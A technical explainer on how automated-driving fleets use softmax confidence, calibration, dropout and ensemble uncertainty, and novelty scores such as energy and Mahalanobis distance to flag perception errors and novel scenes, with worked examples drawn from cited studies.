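# Uncertainty and out-of-distribution scores as signals for finding novel driving scenes

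## What are driving fleets searching for, and what counts as finding it?

Cars with driver-assistance or automated-driving functions carry cameras, often radar, and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The perception system is the software that turns the sensor readings into objects, classes, positions and free space. A company's fleet of such cars records far more driving than people could ever watch, so operators use signals to pick out the scenes that perception may have handled badly. A signal is a number that software computes from a recording or from the perception system's outputs. When a signal crosses a set limit, the software flags the scene by saving it, uploading it or queuing it for review. People can then label the scene by marking by hand what was really there, and engineers can use it to test the perception system or train the next version.

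The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts monitoring methods into three groups. Some learn from examples of past failures, some look for inconsistency over time, between sensors or between models, and some rely on the network's own confidence or uncertainty. A vehicle on the road has no ground truth (the correct answer that a human label supplies) to compare the network's output with, so all of these methods use indirect signals.

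### From sensor to planner

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) summarises how most automated vehicles work as perceive, plan, act. Perception builds a digital model of the surroundings, the planner uses that model to choose the next manoeuvre, and the actuators steer, brake or accelerate.

Perception starts with a detector, usually a neural network, which takes a camera image or a lidar point cloud and proposes candidate objects. Each candidate has a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, usually the largest output of the network's final softmax or sigmoid function. The software then drops every candidate that scores below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a cyclist who scores 0.45 is dropped even though the network proposed him as a candidate. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, estimates speeds and may bridge a gap of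 a few frames. The planner receives only these tracks, so it has no information about the dropped candidates.

Perception can report an object that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed object). Raising the detection threshold removes false alarms but causes more missed objects. Oboril and colleagues also count wrong distances and speeds, and they group all errors by their effect. Some make the situation look more dangerous than it is and can cause needless braking, while others make it look safer and can leave the car without the braking it needs. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that one tracker kept tracking a phantom object 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. In another recording, a different system failed to match a real vehicle in the car's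 own lane for about 16 seconds.

A signal's usefulness depends on where it runs as well as how it works. On the vehicle, it has only present and past frames and must share a computer with the driving software, but its output can still change the drive. Rahman and colleagues, for example, describe monitors that hand control to a human operator or to a simpler, safer system. A signal run on stored logs comes too late to do this, but it can use frames from after the event and networks too large for the car, and its output can be compared with human labels where they exist. It can search only what the vehicle kept, so a signal that needs little computation often has to select data on the vehicle before a more demanding one can examine it.

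### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

None of these errors requires a broken part. The car industry deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems under ISO 26262. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), covers hazards that arise without any malfunction.

A functional insufficiency, in this standard, is a weakness that can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. The weakness may be in the specification, as when an adaptive cruise control follows too closely because its following distance was not completely specified, or in the technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range. A triggering condition is the specific condition of a scenario that activates the weakness. In ISO's example, a car with automatic emergency braking is driving along a highway when the software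 mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and the car brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to this error. The weakness is the poor accuracy of the car's perception, which was also present on every earlier trip.

In the standard's account, the triggering condition activates the insufficiency in one element, such as the detector, which then gives a faulty output. That output, alone or together with others, leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if the surroundings allow it and nobody regains control in time. Because any of these steps may fail to happen, ISO calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can start this sequence, so a newly flagged scene is at most a potential triggering condition.

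The weakness can also be in how perception classifies the road, even if it draws a perfect box around every vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel inside its operational design domain, the conditions its developers designed it for (for example, divided highways with clear lane markings). If perception wrongly classifies a road as meeting those conditions, the function engages and the driver lets go where the car still needs a human to steer.

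ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the four resulting areas: known and not hazardous (Area 1), known and hazardous (Area 2), unknown and hazardous (Area 3), unknown and not hazardous (Area 4). The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Engineers who know of a hazardous scenario can write a test for it, change the system, or restrict the function to roads where the scenario does not occur. They can do none of this for a scenario that nobody has thought of, and test tracks and simulators consist largely of what somebody has thought of. Ordinary traffic has no such limit, which is why an operator hopes that the fleet will run into the scenarios of Area 3 and that a signal will pick them out. One recorded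 example, once understood, moves the scenario into Area 2. (The standard also calls for field monitoring after release, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises it.)

### Novel, hard, wrong, hazardous

No signal directly measures whether a scene is both unknown and hazardous. The available scores respond to related properties, and using them as substitutes mixes up four properties of a scene.

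A scene is novel when it is unlike the network's training data. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, or OOD. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, mention a dog that crosses the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes whose classes do not include dogs, so the network cannot label those pixels correctly. They also mention a pedestrian detector trained in summer that meets people in winter clothes. If the detector finds a man in a thick coat, in plain view on the pavement, the scene is novel but involves no error or danger.

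An input is hard when it is so ambiguous that doubt would remain even with ample training data. A parked car with only a strip of roof visible behind a van is hard but not particularly novel, since city traffic is full of half-covered cars. The detector may well get it right, and a mistake would do no harm if the car is in a side street off the planned route.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, defines a misperception for a task T as an input x whose output y differs from what was there, T(x). This definition doesn't depend on the training data or on whether the input is ambiguous. A detector can miss an ordinary hatchback in good daylight, even after training on thousands like it. If that hatchback is parked 50 metres away in an adjacent lane, an example from Kaul and colleagues, the detector is wrong about a scene that isn't novel, hard or hazardous.

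A scene is hazardous when the vehicle's behaviour in it could cause harm. For a signal that monitors perception, this nearly always means a perception error that could cause harm. In the wider sense of ISO 21448, however, a scene can be hazardous when perception is correct. For example, a badly specified cruise control can drive too close to the car ahead in clear weather on a familiar road, even though perception measures the gap correctly. A score that responds only to perception errors would not flag that scene.

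Novelty depends only on the training dataset, while error depends on the particular network. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω gives the true answer. An input can therefore lie inside the scope of one network and outside that of another trained on the same images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), whose own application is runway detection for landing aircraft, adds the operational design domain as a further boundary. If a driving function is permitted to operate in rain but its training data contain none, a rainy scene lies inside the design domain, outside the training distribution, and possibly still within the model's scope.

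Whether a perception error is hazardous depends on the surrounding traffic. Oboril and colleagues count an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. A false alarm in the neighbouring lane may do neither, and missing the car ahead may have no consequence if that car is pulling away. Their model estimates the collision rate by multiplying the rate of each type of perception error by the probability of being in a situation where that error causes a collision, then adding the results. This assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain could easily violate that assumption because it both degrades the camera image and lengthens the braking distance.

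Kaul and colleagues put a physical quantity on the same step. For a missed object that moves at constant speed in the car's path, their equations reduce to

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)),

where a is the constant braking needed to avoid a collision, Δv the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a standing car at 50 metres demands about 1.1 m/s², a gentle slowing. At 10 metres it demands about 7.1 m/s², not far from the 10 m/s² at which they cap emergency braking. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds of criticality that they had chosen. The range owes something to those thresholds, and no planner took part in the evaluation, so it is a rough guide. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*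 (2023) describes a monitor built on a similar idea, which triggers only when the car's motion plan would be significantly riskier in a plausible corrected scene than in the scene that perception reported.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The difference between novel and hard scenes parallels the statistical distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as heavy occlusion, and more data does not remove it. An operator choosing scenes to label has good reason to care which one a score reflects, because labeling more heavily occluded objects will not make the next one any more informative.

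Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty behave differently in experiments on driving data. In the lidar vehicle detector of *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018), aleatoric uncertainty about a car's position grew as the car drove away and was also affected by occlusion, while epistemic uncertainty showed little relationship with distance. The aleatoric score was only weakly related to the detection's accuracy, so it may be unreliable for finding errors. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that aleatoric uncertainty follows distance more closely in lidar, where the points thin out, whereas the uncertainty of the bounding box in camera images follows occlusion more closely. A fleet that used this score to choose which camera scenes to save would tend to collect partly hidden objects.

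### Counting hits and false flags

In a hypothetical example, people check 1,000 recorded scenes and find a perception error in 100 of them. A signal has scored every scene, and the operator tries two thresholds on those scores.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an error, flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Scenes with an error, not flagged | 40 | 5 |
| Correct scenes, flagged | 45 | 270 |
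| Correct scenes, not flagged | 855 | 630 |
| Recall | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 57% | 26% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 30% |

Recall is the share of real errors that the signal flags, 60 of 100 at the strict threshold. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, 60 of 105. The false-positive rate is the share of correct scenes that the signal flags, 45 of 900. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the abnormal cases. It is 30% for this signal, and lower is better.

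Two other measures cover all thresholds at once. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal scene scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the points for the table's two thresholds with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.89. Average precision is the mean of the precision values across thresholds, each weighted by the recall gained at that threshold. The same table gives about 0.44, against 0.10 for flagging at random. AUROC, the more flattering measure of this signal, does not change with the proportion of errors in the data. Precision and average precision fall as errors become rarer, and on real roads errors are much rarer than one scene in ten.

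The meaning of these numbers also depends on what counted as abnormal. In OOD benchmarks the abnormal inputs are the novel ones, so an FPR95 from such a benchmark measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Nobody may have checked whether perception was wrong on any of those inputs. Guérin and colleagues stress that the same monitor can be tested on detecting novelty or on detecting errors, and that the two results may differ.

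The detector's own recall and precision are calculated over objects. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene from KITTI, another public driving dataset, in which the detector found five of nine objects and reported no false ones, for a recall of 55.6% and a precision of 100%. Two of the four missed objects were safety-critical, and one of the misses was a cyclist, which brought the paper's safety score for the scene to zero. A signal that flagged this scene would have one hit if the operator counts scenes and up to four if the operator counts missed objects. *The missing link* shows how to set the unit in advance by specifying a pattern such as "a miss within 20 metres of the vehicle, in at least 30% of the frames of a drive".

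A signal's value to a fleet depends on how many of perception's real errors it catches and how many of its flags matter. The first is recall, with errors rather than novelty as the target. The second is stricter than precision because it excludes flags on uncritical errors, which are real but could not have affected safe driving. At the strict threshold in the table, 60 of the 105 flags are real errors. If 65% of those were uncritical, the lower end of what Kaul and colleagues measured, 21 flags would matter; at 93%, about four would.

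## How do softmax confidence, dropout and ensembles produce an uncertainty score?

The cheapest signal for a fleet is one that the perception network has already computed. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into K positive values that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logits for car, truck and bus are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Engineers usually compute one of three scores from these probabilities.

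- The maximum softmax probability is the largest value, here 0.844. A low value indicates doubt.
- The margin is the gap between the largest and the second-largest value, here 0.730. A small gap indicates doubt.
- The entropy, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, measures how evenly the values spread over the classes. Here it is 0.524, on a scale from 0 (everything on one class) to ln 3, or 1.099 (an even three-way split).

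With only two classes, the maximum probability, the margin and the entropy all rank inputs in the same order. With more classes, the orders can differ. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum. The first is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.25), while the second is more uncertain by entropy (0.693 against 1.040 nats).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that correct predictions tend to have a higher maximum softmax probability than wrong predictions or predictions on out-of-distribution inputs. They tested this on general image, text and speech data, not driving scenes. Wrong predictions can still have a high maximum softmax probability, so Ferreira and colleagues warn against using raw output scores to detect failures.

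Part of the trouble comes from the softmax formula itself. Its values must add up to 1, so when a dog runs in front of a network that has no class for dogs, softmax still divides the full probability among the known classes. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) stress a related property: adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Logits of −4, −6 and −7 therefore give the same 0.844 as logits of 4, 2 and 1, even though each is 8 lower. Some novelty scores use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

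Many detectors replace softmax with a separate sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), for each class. Each score then depends only on that class's logit, so a logit of 4 gives 0.982 and a logit of −4 gives 0.018. An unfamiliar object can therefore score low for every class, but the detector then treats it as background and drops it.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A confidence of 0.8 works as a probability only if about 80% of the predictions with that confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

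ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes. It gives 600 of them a confidence of about 0.9, and 480 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 400 about 0.6, and 240 of those (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the boxes, so it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. For detectors, researchers use precision instead of accuracy and call the result D-ECE.

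A well-calibrated score can still be bad at finding errors. If 90% of a detector's boxes are correct and it gives every box a score of 0.9, its ECE is zero, but the scores can't help choose which boxes to review.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) showed that modern networks are often badly calibrated and that a simple method called temperature scaling corrects much of the error. It divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. Engineers choose T on held-out labelled data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that grows when the network puts little probability on the true class. With T = 2, the probabilities of car, truck and bus in the example above change from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The car still has the highest probability, because dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change the order of the classes.

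More flexible corrections, which give each class its own scale and offset or mix the logits through a full matrix, can change which class scores highest. Kirscher and colleagues show that these corrections sometimes worsen the segmentation itself (the class assigned to each pixel), partly because engineers fit them on very little data. The calibration sets in their study held 50 images each.

This kind of correction helps less when a fleet picks scenes by ranking. If one rising curve maps old sigmoid scores to new ones, the 1,000 least confident boxes stay the same. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction with separate curves on nuScenes, using isotonic regression to fit a rising step function for each class of a camera-based 3D detector. D-ECE fell from 8.6% to 3.0%, but mean average precision, which depends on how true and false boxes rank within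 each class, only moved from 38.25 to 38.26. Separate curves can move a pedestrian box past a car box in the review queue, but they barely change the order among pedestrians. Calibration does give a threshold a stable meaning, so an operator can estimate how many flagged boxes will be wrong.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several predictions for the same image and compare them, because a single prediction cannot show whether another network, trained equally well on the same data, would have given a different one.

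Dropout randomly disables some of a network's units at each training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. It is normally switched off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same image through the network several times, so each run uses a slightly different network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) justifies the procedure by interpreting each random pattern as an approximate draw from the range of networks compatible with the training data. The spread of the outputs across runs serves as the uncertainty score, but it also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineers choose. Beemelmanns and colleagues used six runs at a rate of 0.3, while Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) used five at 0.1 in *GroupEnsemble*.

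A deep ensemble, proposed by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell in 2017, consists of several complete networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks learn similar answers where training examples are plentiful, but can differ more where examples are scarce. Training and computation both increase in proportion to the number of networks, which is a serious obstacle on a vehicle.

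Either way, the software averages the M outputs into one prediction:

p̄ = (1/M) Σ_m p_m

Predictive entropy is the entropy of this average, H[p̄]. It rises when the individual outputs spread their probability over several classes, and also when they give the highest probability to different classes.

### Splitting the entropy

Predictive entropy divides exactly into two parts:

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σ_m H[p_m] + I

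The sum on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the members' entropies. Researchers use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member. It is zero when all members give the same output and grows as their outputs diverge, so it serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The table shows a two-member ensemble classifying an object as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Each member's entry is the probability it assigns to "pedestrian", and the logarithms are natural.

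| Member A | Member B | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When both members output 0.5, each is uncertain, as might happen with a distant figure whose lower half is behind a parked car. When one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, each is nearly certain but they disagree. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so predictive entropy is the same, but mutual information is 0 in the first and 0.637 in the second. An operator looking for gaps in the training data would want the second case. Members at 0.9 and 0.6 disagree less, and their mutual information is only 0.063.

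When both ensemble members give the same class a probability of 0.99, the predictive entropy is 0.056 and the mutual information is 0. These values are the same whether the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, so an error that all members share gets the same scores as a correct answer. A later section covers how often driving networks share errors, and why.

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are interpretations of these quantities and can be wrong. If nothing in the training data resembles an object, both members may well predict a probability near 0.5. The whole score is then classed as aleatoric, even though labelled examples of that object would have removed the uncertainty. Mutual information also depends on how much the members differ, so a dropout rate close to zero makes it small for every input.

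Rahman and colleagues describe a driving simulator experiment in which mutual information was a promising indicator that a self-driving car was about to crash. They also report work showing that uncertainty measures differ in how they respond to different kinds of sensor degradation, which is a reason to test more than one.

### From class labels to boxes

All of this assumes that the members' outputs correspond one to one, as class scores do in an image classifier and pixels do in ordinary segmentation. But a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from run to run, so the software must first work out which boxes refer to the same object.

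Yang and colleagues use a common procedure that pools the boxes from all runs, sorts them by confidence and takes them one at a time. A box joins an existing cluster if it has the same class and overlaps the cluster strongly enough; otherwise it starts a new one. The overlap measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the threshold is 0.7.

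The next problem is an object that only some of the runs detect. Suppose three of five runs find a cyclist, with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average of those scores is 0.70, which doesn't reflect the two misses. Counting the misses as zeros lowers the average to 0.42. Yang and colleagues multiply the highest score by the share of runs that found the object, which gives 0.8 × 3/5 = 0.48. On Cityscapes, this rule brought D-ECE to 10.4%. Using the highest score alone gave 13.4% and the average score gave 14.1%, both worse than the ordinary single detector's 11.8%, so a poor merging rule can cancel the benefit of having several runs.

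Counting missing boxes as zeros also matters for mutual information. If one of two members scores a pedestrian at 0.9 and the other returns no box, treating the missing box as a probability of 0 gives a mutual information of about 0.53. Leaving the second member out gives 0, which hides the disagreement. The zero is an approximation, because the second member may have had a candidate at 0.28 that its threshold removed. Lowering the threshold before merging keeps such candidates but also leaves many more spurious boxes to match.

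Matching by class also distorts the result. If three runs label a vehicle a truck at 0.8 and two label it a bus at 0.7, the procedure creates two clusters in the same place, with scores of 0.48 and 0.28. The disagreement about class then looks like two weak detections. An operator looking for such disagreements would do better to match on overlap alone and compare the class scores afterwards. Beemelmanns and colleagues discard any cluster that contains a single box. This makes sense for cleaning up a detector's output, but a fleet search is meant to find boxes that one member reports and five others miss.

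Once the boxes are in clusters, their spread gives an uncertainty for position and size. Yang and colleagues compute a weighted mean box b̄ and the covariance

Σ = Σ_i w_i (b_i − b̄)(b_i − b̄)ᵀ

where b_i holds the four coordinates of box i and the weights w_i rise with its confidence. If three equally weighted boxes put a car's left edge at pixels 96, 100 and 104, the variance is 10.7 and the standard deviation about 3.3 pixels. A detector can be sure of the class and unsure of the position, as with a person half hidden by a truck door, and a confidence score alone would not reveal this.

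Matching can go wrong in crowded scenes. On nuScenes, where traffic cones and barriers often stand close together, the clustering used by Beemelmanns and colleagues merged neighbouring objects. Their six-member ensemble reduced the camera detector's mean average precision from 38.3 to 33.2, and D-ECE got slightly worse, rising from 8.6% to 9.1%. Monte Carlo dropout did no better. With other merging strategies and ensemble sizes, calibration stayed at the level of the uncorrected single detector.

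### Changes of weather, city and sensor

Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, set the pattern for testing these scores under shift, meaning on data that differ from the training data. They tested general classification tasks rather than driving, and found that calibration worsened as the shift grew, that a temperature fitted on clean data stopped helping much, and that deep ensembles performed best under shift. The table compares D-ECE, in percent, from two 2026 studies on driving data.

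| Study and test | Source of the confidence | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: Cityscapes, then synthetic fog | Single detector | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| | Deep ensemble | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues: nuScenes camera detector, then corrupted inputs | Uncorrected | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| | One isotonic curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 |
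| | One isotonic curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues: nuScenes lidar detector, then corrupted inputs | Uncorrected | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| | One isotonic curve for all classes | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| | One isotonic curve per class | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The two studies select and average boxes differently, so the rows are comparable only within a study. In fog, the ensemble was almost as well calibrated as the single detector was in clear weather. This is a real improvement, but the fog was artificial and mean average precision still fell from 38.8 to 26.4. The five ensemble members also shared one frozen encoder (the part of the network that extracts image features), so any change the fog caused in those features affected all five. Fully separate networks might have disagreed more.

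Beemelmanns and colleagues corrupted the camera and lidar data in ten ways at three levels of severity. For the camera detector, a single curve for all classes was still about one percentage point better than the uncorrected scores. Separate curves per class were still about 5.6 points better, although their remaining error more than doubled. The team also trained and calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore. There D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 8.5% with a temperature per class and 5.1% with an isotonic curve per class. An extra term that adjusts the correction for candidates with unfamiliar internal features lowered it to 3.6%. This combination of confidence and a novelty score improved nearly every comparison under shift, though mostly by small amounts on the corrupted data.

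These figures exclude objects that fall below the confidence threshold, because D-ECE averages only over the boxes that the detector outputs. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured missed objects using an unmodified detector trained on everyday photographs. On the driving dataset BDD100K, they chose a confidence threshold on clear days that was meant to keep missed objects to 20%, but at night the detector missed 28% to 36%. They also summarise a 2023 experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, in which a detector trained on one driving dataset and tested on another missed 58% of the objects while only 13% of its boxes were wrong, so a fleet that checked only the boxes would have concluded that the detector was working well.

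Taylor and colleagues could restore the 20% target at night by lowering the threshold, but this produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Many of the missing objects were therefore among the candidates, with scores no better than those of large numbers of spurious boxes. No single rising curve could fix that, since the order of the scores was the problem. (The work is still in progress, and the authors present it as a baseline for a better decision rule.)

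For ranking errors more generally, the broadest recent comparison on driving scenes is *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026). Smith and Ferrie used Cityscapes and VIPER, a dataset of simulated driving images, with three backbones, the part of a network that extracts features. They tested Monte Carlo dropout, predictions from earlier video frames, and test-time augmentation, which averages the network's results over altered copies of an image, such as a mirrored one. They did not test deep ensembles.

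Smith and Ferrie used the risk-coverage curve to measure how well uncertainty scores rank errors. They sorted images by uncertainty, gradually removed the most uncertain ones, and tracked the segmentation error on the rest. If the score ranks errors well, this error falls quickly. They compared the results with the best that one ordinary network could achieve without repeated runs, a stricter baseline than many papers use.

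Repeated runs often improved calibration in ordinary segmentation, sometimes by more than 10%, but were much less helpful for ranking errors. In panoptic segmentation, which must also separate one car from the next, the single network was the better choice. Elsewhere, test-time augmentation alone usually matched or beat more elaborate combinations. No pairing of dataset and backbone gave a dependable improvement. When Smith and Ferrie trained on real images and tested on simulated ones, or the reverse, absolute performance fell sharply for all methods, though this is a harsher change than driving in a different city. They advise deploying the simple baseline first, where errors are not critical.

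These results support repeated runs less for finding errors than for correcting probabilities. Kirscher and colleagues caution that ensemble predictions are often still miscalibrated, and they apply a correction to the averaged output.

### Single-pass substitutes

Since every additional run costs time, researchers have looked for ways to get a similar score from one. The simplest adds outputs for the variance of each box coordinate. For a coordinate with predicted value x̂, true value x₀ and predicted log-variance u, the training loss is

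L = ½ [ (x̂ − x₀)² · exp(−u) + u ]

A large error adds less to the loss when u is large, but u itself also adds to the loss. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the typical squared error for similar inputs. This variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as the noise in a distant lidar measurement.

On nuScenes, the learned variances were much better calibrated than the spread of an ensemble. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared each interval's stated coverage with its actual coverage. A 90% interval, for example, should contain the true value nine times in ten. Their error measure ranges from 0% for perfect agreement to 50%. For the box centres of the camera detector, the error was 4.4% with the learned variances, 28.9% with the ensemble and 35.9% with Monte Carlo dropout. A formula that used only the object's class and distance reached 2.4%, so much of the average position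 error is predictable from these two alone. On corrupted data, the formula's error rose to 7.4%, compared with 5.1% for the learned variances.

Evidential networks aim at the epistemic part. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use one to separate known from unknown objects in driving scenes. In place of probabilities, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes. The software then computes

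α_k = e_k + 1,  S = Σ_k α_k,  p_k = α_k / S,  vacuity = K / S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. Vacuity measures how little total evidence there is. With two classes and almost no evidence for either, p is 0.5 and vacuity is close to 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, p is still 0.5 but vacuity is only 0.02. A single pass therefore gives the same distinction as the two-member ensemble, between members that contradict each other and members that are both undecided.

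Evidential networks lack the independent predictions that an ensemble gets from separately trained networks. They learn the amount of evidence as another output, using a training loss that rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others. Because ordinary training images contain no examples of unknown objects, Hölle and colleagues paste foreign objects into street scenes, though they acknowledge that these only approximate real unknowns. On a small artificial problem, their evidential classifier was less overconfident than a standard classifier outside the range of its training data.

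*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a paper on spotting drones, reports a finding by Durasov and colleagues that standard evidential losses do not carry over directly to object detectors. Almost every candidate in an image is background, and this imbalance makes the network underconfident about the real objects. A driving detector with a fixed confidence threshold would then miss some of them.

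Another approach trains a second network to predict when the first is wrong. Rahman and colleagues describe ConfidNet, which predicts the probability that the main network gave to the *true* class. When the main network is wrong, that probability must be below 0.5, even if the maximum softmax probability is 0.95. The true class is unknown on the road, so ConfidNet estimates this probability from the input. In tests on classification and segmentation, it predicted failures better than the maximum softmax probability did. However, its estimate is also a learned output, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar scenes for the same reasons as the main network.

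A compromise is to duplicate only a small part of the detector. Yang and colleagues used a detector that finds objects with learned vectors called queries, each of which gathers information about one possible object. Their method runs five separate groups of queries through the same network at once and treats the five sets of boxes as the outputs of five ensemble members. This makes the network only 0.7% larger. On Cityscapes, the method's calibration error (D-ECE) was 10.4%, compared with 11.8% for the single detector and 9.8% for the ensemble. In fog the gap to the ensemble widened, with 14.4% for the query groups and 12.1% for the ensemble. This fits the expectation that members sharing nearly all their weights also share more of their mistakes.

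## How do novelty detectors measure distance from the training data?

A novelty detector compares an input with the network's training data and returns a novelty score, which rises with the distance between them. Confidence and ensemble scores instead measure uncertainty about a prediction. Novelty detectors differ mainly in what they compare (logits, internal features or raw pixels) and in how they summarise the training data.

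Much of this literature uses FPR95 in reverse, with normal inputs as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of abnormal inputs that the detector misses when its threshold is set to flag 5% of normal inputs.

### Energy of the logits

The energy score needs nothing beyond the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

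where T is a temperature, normally 1. High energy counts as novel. The logits (4, 2, 1) and (−4, −6, −7), which give identical softmax outputs, have energies of −4.17 and 3.83. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The energy scores for the same two images were −11.19 and −7.11. Averaged over six datasets of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence missed 51.0% of the images and energy missed 33.0%, though energy had a slightly lower AUROC on two of the six.

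The paper describes energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs. That link is loose for an ordinary classifier, because its training loss depends only on the softmax output and so doesn't directly determine the overall level of the logits, which affects the energy score.

### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

Feature-based detectors use the vector of numbers from which the network computes its logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in this feature space and that all the clouds have the same shape. The procedure has four steps.

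1. Run every training image through the network and keep its feature vector f(x).
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ from the deviations of all vectors from their own class means.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

d²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

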